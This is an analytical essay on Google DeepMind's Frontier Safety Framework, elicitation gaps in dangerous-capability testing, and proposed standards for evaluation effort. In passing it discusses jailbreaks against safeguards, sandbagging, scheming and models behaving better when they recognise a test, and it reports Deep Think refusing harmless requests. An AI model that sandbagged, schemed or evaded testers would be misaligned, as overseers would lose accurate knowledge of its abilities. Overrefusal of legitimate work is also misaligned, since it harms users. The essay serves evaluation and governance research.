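The process has two margins for error. The safety buffer is the distance between the alert threshold and the CCL, and is meant to cover progress between rounds of tests. Google DeepMind also applies a safety margin when it decides on the CCL itself, to allow for the limits of its threat modelling and evaluations. An allowance for weak elicitation belongs in this second margin, but the company hasn't published the margin's size. The buffer is easier to check because an early version of the Framework gave numbers for it.

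### A buffer of about six times

In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time their effective compute grew six-fold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute is the computing used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* interprets this as a safety buffer of at least six times effective compute. This reading is reasonable because, with a smaller buffer, a model just below the alert threshold could cross the CCL before the next test.

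The six-fold figure came from the testing interval, not from any estimate of what the tests missed. Google DeepMind listed better elicitation as future work in the same document.

The two most recent versions of Google DeepMind's framework set no fixed interval between tests. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) calls for testing new models and existing ones that have materially improved. Version 3.1 calls for testing an improved model only if the company also believes that the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Both rules apply to new versions of a model, so a better scaffold for an unchanged model doesn't trigger a new assessment, although the company also monitors its models after release.

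### Elicitation measured in compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) offer a way to compare missed elicitation with a buffer measured in compute. For a technique that improves a finished model, they estimate how many times more training compute the model would have needed to do as well without it. They call this multiple the compute-equivalent gain.

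For example, Toolformer is a small language model that its developers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

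Most of the techniques in the survey produced a gain of more than five, and some produced more than 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, so many outsiders could afford it.

Let g be the elicitation gap as a multiple of compute, and let r be the factor by which effective compute grows before the next test. With a six-fold buffer, a model that scores just below the alert threshold stays below the CCL only if g × r is less than 6.

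Researchers disagree about how quickly r grows. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to match a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, counting gains from post-training. An older estimate, which focused on pre-training, was a factor of about three a year. The table shows how long the buffer would last at each rate if the developer didn't also use more training compute.

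| Elicitation gap, g | Growth before the CCL | At 3× a year | At 16× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6× | 20 months | 7.8 months | 5.3 months |
| 2× | 3× | 12 months | 4.8 months | 3.2 months |
| 5× | 1.2× | 2 months | 24 days | 16 days |
| 10× | None left | Already past the CCL | Already past the CCL | Already past the CCL |

Without an elicitation gap, testing every three months would be frequent enough even at the fastest rate of progress. The buffer would just about cover a two-fold gap. With a five-fold gap, it would run out within weeks at the newer rates, and with a ten-fold gap, the model would already have been past the CCL when it scored below the alert threshold. The faster rates may overstate the problem, because they describe developers catching up with existing models, and progress at the frontier may be slower.

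### Which gains count towards the gap

Only techniques that the testers left out and that an attacker could use count towards g. In the survey, encouraging a model to reason step by step had a gain of more than nine on many benchmarks, but Google DeepMind's cyber tests already include written planning, tools and repeated attempts. The company's report on Gemini 3 Pro doesn't mention task-specific fine-tuning or a trained verifier (a second model that picks the best of many answers). Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 26 for a verifier on a mathematics benchmark, and about ten for training a small model on a larger model's explanations.

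These numbers may not carry over to hacking or biology. Many of the techniques help only with certain kinds of task, and Davidson and colleagues took their data from other teams' papers instead of running experiments. They don't have high confidence in any single estimate, though they consider the estimates informative as a group. Many of the estimates are lower bounds, and combining techniques can produce larger gains. Training on cleaner scientific data gave a gain of more than 67 on mathematics benchmarks, and combining it with a majority vote among several answers gave a gain of more than 2,000 on two of those benchmarks.

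Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* gives a more recent estimate, comparing OpenAI's o1 with the earlier GPT-4o. On science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models had a gain of about ten. Current Gemini models already reason before they answer, so this gain isn't part of their elicitation gap. But it shows that the gain from a single new training method can exceed a six-fold buffer. Someone who had stolen an older model's weights could have applied the new method to that model.

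Google DeepMind's figures for the Gemini 2.5 generation also changed. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published in August, reported that Deep Think solved four of the 12 hard challenges on the key skills benchmark and did better overall than the 2.5 Pro models. In November, the company gave the 2.5 models' score as six. By then, it had raised the number of attempts for 2.5 Pro from 50 to 100 per challenge. The extra attempts may explain the rise, but the benchmark had also grown from 48 challenges to 50, and the company may have changed some of the hard ones or tested a different version of the model.

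The buffer is most reliable when a model scores far below the alert threshold, as Google DeepMind reported for Gemini 3 Pro on machine-learning research. If a model would need three times as much effective compute just to reach the threshold, the limit on g × r rises from 6 to 18, which is enough to cover a five-fold gap and three-fold growth. The buffer gives the least protection in cyber, where the models are already past the alert threshold.

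Davidson and colleagues also recommend a safety buffer, in which protective measures start at a lower level of ability than the one known to be dangerous. Their buffer is meant to cover later improvements to the same model. A developer that wants to cover both the elicitation gap and the interval between tests has to multiply the two allowances, so a five-fold gap and a six-fold interval require a 30-fold buffer.

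### Deep Think and the biology threshold

Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025 although it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to the model card, the company concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold, based largely on the judgment of 15 experts, eight from inside the company and seven from outside. They estimated that the model gave substantial help with some parts of an attack. The company wanted to study further whether it had reached the CCL.

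Google DeepMind released the model with extra safeguards and an internal safety case, a structured argument that those safeguards dealt with the risks the company had identified. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case before the launch.

By November, Google DeepMind had concluded that Deep Think had not reached the CCL. It attributes this conclusion to "subsequent analysis" but doesn't describe the analysis. If new experts had tried harder to get dangerous help from the model and failed, that would be good evidence that the elicitation gap was small. Re-examining the same transcripts would be much weaker evidence.

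The company had also rewritten its CCLs in September. The table paraphrases three of them as they stood in version 1.0, during the Deep Think tests, and during the Gemini 3 Pro tests.

| Area | Version 1.0, May 2024 | Deep Think, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (later all four kinds of weapon) | Enables a non-expert to develop known biological threats | Helps a low-resourced actor enough to substantially raise their ability to cause mass casualties | Helps low- to medium-resourced actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
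| Cyber | Enables an amateur to carry out sophisticated, severe attacks | Makes high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Speeding up AI research | Could speed up research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Can speed up AI progress, or has done so, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate | Has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates |

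Under the new rules, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold that Deep Think had reached under the old ones. But it did better than Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks, and its score on a virology test was not significantly different. Google DeepMind says the updated Framework is better calibrated to real-world harm. This is a reasonable aim, since a model can know more biology without making an attack more likely. However, readers can't tell how much the threshold moved, because the company doesn't report whether Deep Think would have reached the new one.

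Version 3.1 makes it easier to move a threshold again. Under version 3.0, if a model reached an alert threshold but was still quite distant from the CCL, the response plan could include additional ways of assessing its capabilities. Under version 3.1, the plan may include updating the threshold if the risks remain acceptable and the model remains distant from the CCL. But the evidence that the model is distant comes largely from the company's own tests. If those tests missed a lot of the model's ability, the company could raise the threshold when it should not.

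### Gemini 3 Pro and the cyber threshold

In cyber, the alert threshold has given little new warning since Gemini 2.5 Pro first reached it. Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro reached it too, and each time Google DeepMind concluded that the model was still below the CCL. If the buffer covered only one testing interval's progress, Gemini 3 Pro should have been close to the CCL by November 2025. Google DeepMind's conclusion implies that it either set the threshold cautiously low or underestimated the model.

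The evidence that Google DeepMind had set the alert threshold early was that Gemini 3 Pro failed all 13 v2 challenges in preliminary results. Once the model had passed that threshold, no buffer remained to absorb an error in the v2 test. Google DeepMind also didn't state how many of the 13 challenges a model would have to solve before the company could no longer rule out that it had reached the CCL.

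The new definition of the CCL makes the verdict harder to check. The old one set the threshold at a ten-fold cut in costs, which outsiders could at least have compared with an estimate. To apply the new one, they would need to know how much expected harm counts as severe and how the company estimates harm from the results of 13 practice attacks.

"Cannot rule out" would have been the safer verdict for Gemini 3 Pro, at least until the v2 results were final. Google DeepMind kept its cyber safeguards anyway and thought they substantially reduced the risk. But under its rules, only a model that had reached a CCL needed a safety case, so the company could rely on the safeguards without having to show they were sufficient.

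### What "cannot rule out" changes

If Google DeepMind concludes that a model has not reached a CCL, the case for releasing it rests on what the model can't do, and a large elicitation gap could undermine that case. When the company "cannot rule out" that the model has reached the CCL, it treats the model as if it might have the ability and has to show that attackers can't get at it. The elicitation gap then matters much less.

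Google DeepMind described several layers of protection for Deep Think. The model and the system around it block dangerous answers, rate limits slow anyone trying to collect them, and an automated monitor flags suspicious use for people to review, after which the company can disable the account. The company argues that building one of these weapons would take many exchanges over a long period, which gives the monitor more chances to detect it. This argument is weaker for cyberattacks, since an attacker may need only one session to find a flaw and can then continue without the model.

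Tests of safeguards also depend on how hard the testers try. A red team looks for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and a better-equipped attacker may find one the red team missed. Even if 200 attempts with the same method all fail, the success rate could still be up to 1.5% per attempt, by the calculation used earlier for hacking challenges. However, a company can fix a jailbreak or close an account after release, but it can't remove an ability from stolen weights.

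Limiting the risk from stolen weights depends on security instead. Google DeepMind reported that its protections for Deep Think's weights met the level its Framework required at the time, Security Level 2 on a scale by the research organisation RAND. Version 3.1 of the Framework recommends a higher standard, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has about eight pages on safeguards against misuse, including tests of what the safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks in the cyber, chemical and biological domains. The report also has a section on trusted access. A company needs this kind of evidence when it can't rule out a CCL, and the evidence is useful even when the company thinks it can.

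The more cautious verdict has drawbacks for legitimate users. Deep Think sometimes refused harmless requests, though the company doesn't attribute this to the new safeguards. A model that was never dangerous might refuse to help a biologist with a vaccine. These drawbacks are a reason to improve elicitation, because a developer that can show its elicitation gap is small can release a weak model with looser restrictions.

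### Machine-learning research

Google DeepMind makes an exception for machine-learning research, where it can use its own rate of progress as evidence, on the grounds that outsiders are unlikely to try much harder. Under version 3.0, it could base the alert threshold on that progress instead of test scores.

The argument works well for the CCL on speeding up AI research. The current definition covers only acceleration that has already happened, so an ability that nobody has elicited doesn't count. The company can observe its own projects, where thousands of hours of ordinary work may reveal more than five benchmark tasks do.

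A measure of past acceleration can't give early warning. The definition that applied to Deep Think included models that *could* speed up AI progress, and it suggested a threshold of twice the 2020–2024 pace. The current definition has no number and no fixed baseline, so if AI gradually speeds up research over several years, the faster pace could become part of the historical rate.

In its October 2026 report, Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. According to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement (using AI to help build its successors) was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

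Both statements could be true. AI might be doing a growing share of the work while progress continues at its usual rate, for example because new improvements are getting harder to find. Kavukcuoglu may also have had more recent work in mind than the report covered. But if AI is a major factor in the gains, the company should publish how it measures acceleration and what result would count as substantial. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether its models are approaching the CCL.

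The argument is weaker for the other research CCL, which covers a model that *can* fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. A new model might have this ability before staff have reorganised their work around it. Other frontier developers may also use better methods than Google DeepMind, even if they don't try harder. So the company's own experience is useful evidence about this CCL, but it can't replace tests with strong elicitation.

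### Criticism of inability arguments

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman argued in 2025 that developers' published results mostly fail to justify their safety conclusions. The criticism applies to the cyber verdict on Gemini 3 Pro, for which Google DeepMind published a score of zero but not how many attempts the model was allowed or what score would have changed the verdict. It applies less to the August verdict on Deep Think, because the company admitted that its evidence was inconclusive and relied on safeguards.

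Google DeepMind has some good replies. It withholds details of its threat models to prevent misuse, and its experts see transcripts that it can't safely publish. Some of its tests are also easier than the real work. The Deep Think card points out that its machine-learning tasks need less background and preparation than most modern research. A model that fails an easy version of a job probably can't do the hard version, so these tests have a safety margin of their own. None of this justifies withholding attempt budgets or the scores that would change a verdict, which would be of little help to an attacker.

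Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims, is more explicit than most. Phuong and colleagues reason that severe harm from scheming would require both stealth and situational awareness, so the conclusion would still hold if the tests failed to detect only one of these abilities.

The protection this gives depends on whether the tests fail for the same reasons. Suppose weak elicitation had a 20% chance of hiding each ability. If the two errors were independent, the chance of missing both abilities would be 4%. If one bad scaffold or a sandbagging model caused both errors, the chance could be as high as 20%.

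It was also unclear which decision the argument was meant to support. In November 2025, Google DeepMind had no explicit criteria for accepting risk based on these tests, yet it relied on Gemini 3 Pro's low scores to play down the outside testers' findings on deception.

Version 3.1 gives the tests a clearer role. If a model reaches the new Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness, the company will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from internal use. It can also consider whether the model is inclined to act against its developers. Testers can study a model's inclinations without finding the limit of its abilities, but a model that recognises the test could behave better than it would in real use.

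## Proposed standards for elicitation effort

In its Framework, Google DeepMind promises "appropriate" scaffolding and inference compute, but it decides for itself what is appropriate. Regulators, government institutes and research groups have proposed firmer rules. Some set a minimum level of effort, and others cover how to run the tests, what to publish or who should check the results. Only the European Union's proposal is backed by a regulator, and Google has signed it.

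### The EU's minimum effort

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most capable models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives companies one way to meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, a list similar to the one in Google DeepMind's Framework.

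Companies that sign this chapter agree to test their models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They have to minimise the risk of missing abilities and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. The chapter's examples of how to do this include inference compute, scaffolding, tools, prompt engineering and fine-tuning. Signatories also have to meet two minimum conditions:

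- Their testers must match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the relevant risk scenario.
- Their tests must match the way people will probably use the model, including the scaffolds and tools in planned products and in known products built on similar models.

The condition on attackers turns the comparison between S(e) and S(a) into a rule. Google DeepMind counts the use of stolen models as misuse, so it would struggle to justify leaving fine-tuning out of its tests.

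The condition on products also matters for Google, because the company builds, and so knows about, hacking agents such as Big Sleep and CodeMender. Unless it can rule out a similar use of a new Gemini model, its cyber tests should use a scaffold at least as good as those agents.

The Code's glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond "best practice", the method developers generally accept as best. A company therefore can't defend a weak test by pointing out that its competitors' tests are just as weak. The required effort also rises as methods improve. After AISI showed that recent models make good use of 50 million tokens per attempt, a much smaller budget became harder to defend as state of the art.

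However, the chapter sets no minimum number of attempts, steps or tokens, and it doesn't describe the attackers whom testers have to match. It is more specific about security, where the European Commission describes a non-state attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A similar description would make the elicitation rule much easier to check. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost $10 on average, so a tenth of that €1 million would pay for roughly 10,000 attempts. If Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 tries at each of the 13 challenges in v2, it made 975 attempts.

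Under the Code, testers should also have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, engineers to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores, and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Commission considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests.

A company can do less if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed in full. To qualify, the new model must not score higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. To use this exemption for Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google DeepMind would have to explain why the model's gain over Gemini 3.1 Pro on MLE-Bench was minor, or why the benchmark wasn't relevant.

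### Enforcement since August 2026

Google was one of the Code's 26 early signatories in the summer of 2025, according to Euronews (2025). Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Google's head of EU government affairs confirmed the company's signature a year later (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*).

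The Code is voluntary, and a company may show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. But the Act's duties have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, three months before Google DeepMind published its report on Gemini 3 Pro. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, had no power to enforce the duties during their first year.

It gained that power on 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that a recent amendment postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems but left this date unchanged. Regulators can now demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). PPC Land's *Google commits to EU AI Code amid compliance concerns* puts the maximum fine at 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million.

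The European Commission plans to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. The AI Office could therefore ask Google DeepMind for the numbers missing from its public reports, such as the step limit for Gemini 3 Pro and the number of attempts on v2. Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model, and they can show that their tests are reproducible by giving it their test code and elicitation techniques. Google may already have given the AI Office more than it has published.

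Google DeepMind's wording suggests it had the Code in mind. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, the company considers whether outside tests revealed deficiencies in its "systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes", which is the Code's vocabulary rather than the Framework's.

### METR's minimum effort

METR (2024) published much more detailed guidelines in March 2024, offering them as a voluntary example for others to adapt. METR designed them for tests of whether a model can act autonomously, but noted in a companion protocol that the advice on elicitation could help with any capability test.

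As a baseline for elicitation, the guidelines recommend that testers give the model at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent. Testers should use the best available scaffold, which should at least let the model reason in writing, use a command line, see the output and manage long tasks. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they should use the highest-scoring one.

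Testers then work through the remaining failures on a set of practice tasks and sort them into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are refusals, badly formatted answers and bugs in the test.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea.
- Trade-offs have an easy fix on one task that could do harm on another. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

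Testers have to fix every spurious failure, even if it first appears in the final test. They can rerun the task, continue from the point of failure or count the run as a success. They should try to remove real failures during practice, but any that appear in the final test still count as failures.

METR classes a run that stops early because of an incorrect token or time limit as a spurious failure. Under these rules, if Gemini 3 Pro was making progress on a v2 challenge when it reached Google DeepMind's step limit, the testers would have to extend the run or count the challenge as solved.

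METR also says that reviewers should treat it as evidence of gaming if excluding or repeating runs significantly lowers the total score. At the end, the testers should explain every run that fell short of full marks and state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to prove them wrong.

That declaration is the most useful part of the guidelines, because someone can test it. A company that declares that another team is unlikely to do much better is making a prediction, which it wouldn't be doing if it only called its elicitation "appropriate". The accuracy of its predictions over several models would show how far to trust it.

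When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation by this method or checked that failures fall neatly into the three kinds. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". In August 2025, METR (2025) released a template for safety frameworks, whose wording companies can copy freely. The template has sections on qualified testers, adequate resources and rigorous evaluations.

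### Rules for running the tests

Other proposals don't specify the amount of effort but try to make the work more careful. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that the institute uses for its own tests and encourages others to adopt. Under the checklist, researchers establish a baseline, choose their type of analysis and run a small pilot study. They keep information about the test tasks from leaking into the set-up, and allow for differences between the tasks they tune on and those they score. They also record methods that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

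A baseline would have shown how much Gemini 3 Pro gained from its new tools and longer step limit. Unsuccessful methods are also informative, because a v2 score of zero with five different scaffolds would be much stronger evidence that the model lacked the ability than a zero with one.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes emerging industry practice and is not binding. It lists good elicitation among the conditions for a valid test, along with consistent procedures, suitable baselines and sound statistics. It also recommends some separation between the staff who develop a model and those who assess it.

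Testing every model in the same way can conflict with eliciting the best performance from each. To compare two models fairly, testers might give both the same prompt and tools, but those may suit one model much better than the other. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, offers a sensible solution. Testers should always score answers in the same way, but they can vary how they obtain those answers when they want to know what a model is capable of. Google DeepMind took this approach when it gave Gemini 3 Pro tools that earlier models had lacked.

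The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the UK and the US. Its guidance is for independent evaluators and has no legal force. Under the guidance, testers should document every change they make to a prompt or setting, why they made it and how it affected the results. They should also record the number of attempts, the reasoning effort and whether safeguards were on.

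The network suggests splitting a benchmark into three parts so that testers don't fit a set-up to the tasks it will be scored on. Testers explore with two to five items, tune on 70–80% of the benchmark and keep the other 20–30% for the final score. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and they would work badly for Google DeepMind's v2 benchmark. Models could solve only one of its 13 challenges, and a random final set of three would leave that one out 77% of the time (10/13). It would be better to tune on the 50 challenges in v1 and then run all 13 in v2.

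The guidance also leaves out most of the tests that matter for Google DeepMind's decisions. It covers automated tests such as multiple-choice questions, but not tests of agents, expert red-teaming or trials with human users. The network does note that many of the practices also apply to agents. Of Google DeepMind's tests, that leaves only the biology benchmarks in scope, and elicitation probably matters least on those.

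American guidance is voluntary and still largely in draft. NIST published a draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The network's guidance, which builds on AI 800-2, still cited the draft in July. An earlier NIST draft, AI 800-1, deals with the misuse of powerful models. Its second version was open for comment until March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

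In August 2026, NIST proposed a four-stage method for designing assessments of any kind of AI system in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, and invited comments until 6 October. Because the method is so broad, it is unlikely to settle how many attempts a model should get at a hacking challenge.

### Rules about disclosure

A disclosure rule lets a company choose how much effort to put into elicitation but requires it to report that choice. The Future of Life Institute has in effect tested this approach by comparing what eight developers published with the EU's elicitation requirement. It found nothing relevant from five of them. It found that Google DeepMind had reported using scaffolds, tools, repeated attempts and prompt engineering for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Institute's entry for that model lists no fine-tuning and no refusal-free version, whereas its entries for Anthropic's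 Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 both include versions trained only to be helpful.

Google DeepMind published more about its machine-learning tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for Gemini 3 Pro. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it mentioned two ways of dividing up about 32 hours, either into 43 runs of 45 minutes or into 16 runs of two hours. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, it described only the two-hour runs. A disclosure standard could prevent such omissions by listing the settings that every report must include.

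Stelling and colleagues graded companies' safety policies on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would still score only 54%. It would score 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas, so companies have relatively little to learn from each other's policies there.

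These grades measure written commitments, and a company may test more thoroughly than its policy promises. But written commitments are becoming more legally significant. Stelling and colleagues explain that a California law, SB-53, requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. It is still unclear what counts as a violation.

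The California law may discourage companies from being as precise as outsiders need. A company that promises 100 attempts per challenge breaks its promise if it makes 75, but it could defend almost any number if it had promised only "appropriate" effort. A rule that specifies which numbers companies must publish after each test would avoid this problem, because they could choose a different budget for each model and would only have to report it accurately.

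### Outside checks

Disclosure can show how hard a company tried, but not how much more another team would have found. Under the Code, signatories must use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own testers, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. A signatory that starts looking early and cannot find qualified evaluators, for example after a public call open for 20 business days, may go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty. Signatories may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs to the model without the evaluators' permission.

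Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. They criticise the Code for not specifying what "appropriate" access means, and propose three levels of access. The criticism is slightly harsh, since the Code does mention the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and versions with few safeguards. But testers get most of these only "as appropriate", so a company could offer little more than an ordinary chat window and argue that this was enough.

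The most important kinds of access for elicitation are permission to fine-tune the model and a version that doesn't refuse. Without them, an evaluator can't reproduce what someone who stole the weights could do, however skilled the team is. The next most important thing is time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model on tasks it already has, so a team that has to build a new hacking agent would probably need more than the Code's 20 business days.

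A public elicitation bounty would bring in more people by paying anyone who got a higher score from the same model on the same task. Companies already use bounties for security. The Code includes them among its security measures, and Google DeepMind lists a vulnerability reward programme among the protections for Gemini 3 Pro.

Google DeepMind could start with the v1 challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all the hard v1 challenges, so the company would lose little by releasing them. Entrants would get Gemini 2.5 Pro and try to solve the six that the 2.5 models had failed. If many people tried for a month and solved none, the original test was probably thorough. If somebody solved four with a better scaffold, Google DeepMind would have a direct measurement of its elicitation gap and a better scaffold for the next model.

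A bounty would work less well for biology, where a winning entry might be instructions for building a weapon. The company would have to restrict the bounty to vetted experts, which would make it much like hiring outside evaluators and paying them by results.

### How the Gemini 3 Pro report compares

The table compares Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro with the main requirements. "Not disclosed" means the report doesn't contain enough information to judge.

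| Requirement | Proposed by | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, a command line and other tools | METR | Met | The cyber tests had all three |
| Fix or rerun spurious failures | METR | Partly met | Staff looked for 12 kinds of failure; no figures on reruns |
| Explain every failed run | METR | Not met | Spot checks of a sample |
| Declare that no easy improvement is known | METR | Not met | No declaration |
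| Match the elicitation abilities of relevant attackers | European Commission | Not disclosed | No comparison with attackers' effort |
| Match the tools in planned and known products | European Commission | Not disclosed | No comparison with Google's own agents |
| Fine-tune for the tests (given as an example) | European Commission | Not disclosed | No mention of it |
| Minimise the risk of sandbagging | European Commission | Partly met | Automated checks everywhere; manual checks in two areas |
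| Give testers the version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate | European Commission | Not disclosed | No description of the version's safeguards |
| Allow enough time, typically 20 business days | European Commission | Not disclosed | No dates or durations |
| Use independent evaluators with adequate access and time | European Commission | Partly met | Outside groups took part; access and time unknown |
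| Tune on different tasks from those scored | AI Security Institute | Not disclosed | No account of how staff developed the scaffold |
| Record attempts, settings and safeguards | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Partly met | Attempts and tools given; exact step limit and safeguards missing |
| Report statistical uncertainty | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Partly met | Intervals for RE-Bench; none for the zero on v2 |

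The report clearly meets one of the 14 requirements, partly meets five and fails two. Outsiders can't tell whether it meets the other six. This count doesn't show whether Google broke any rules, because METR's guidelines are voluntary, the network published its guidance eight months after the report, and the AI Office may have received details that the public hasn't.

The six undisclosed items include the ones that matter most for the elicitation gap, such as fine-tuning, refusals and the comparison with attackers. Google DeepMind could disclose most of them in a page, without running new tests. Meeting the requirements it fails would take more work, especially METR's requirement to explain every failed run.

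### Objections to a standard

The most obvious objection is cost. If all 975 possible attempts on v2 failed and a person needed 20 minutes to read and explain each one, the work would take 325 hours, or about eight weeks for one employee. Google could afford that, and could also have a model sort the transcripts first, but it would be a serious burden for a small company or a non-profit evaluator. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open which practices evaluators should prioritise when money is short. A standard could reasonably require more work from companies whose models are close to a dangerous threshold, and less when a model fails even the easy tests.

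Delay is a bigger problem for a company with frequent releases. Twenty business days is four weeks, and only three months passed between the reports on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But much of the work can happen before a model is final. Google DeepMind already runs several of its tests on a similar earlier version, and an agent built for one model can be the starting point for the next. A minimum period is still useful because a company under pressure might skip the last round of improvements.

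Developers also worry that publishing their methods would help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold a prompt that gets weapon-making instructions out of a model, or a scaffold that breaks into networks unusually well, but not the number of attempts, the step limit or whether testers fine-tuned the model. Developers can give sensitive details to the AI Office or a government institute and publish a short statement of what they handed over.

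A detailed standard could also be out of date within months. In an outline for a possible international standard on AI testing, NIST decided against recommending specific methods because the field is changing so fast. A limit of 10 million tokens per attempt would have looked generous in early 2025, but some of AISI's hacking tasks now need more. The EU's "state of the art" wording avoids this problem but leads to arguments about what the state of the art is. A standard could instead set a stopping rule, like AISI's planned minimum informative budgets, so that the required effort rises as models become able to use more tokens.

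The most basic objection is that testers can't prove any amount of effort is enough. *Development and interpretation of evals is complicated* argues that showing that no future technique could get a system to do something would require something like a complete science of AI. At best, testers can make a judgment based on past trends in elicitation and how much their tests cover.

No elicitation standard can guarantee that testers have reached a model's limit, but that is a weak reason not to have one. Engineers can't prove that a bridge will survive every possible load, yet they still specify the loads it has to bear. A standard for elicitation can similarly specify an attacker's skill, budget, time and access to the weights. Testers can then show that they outdid that attacker. Their evidence covers only the methods available at the time, so they have to renew it for as long as the model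 is in use.
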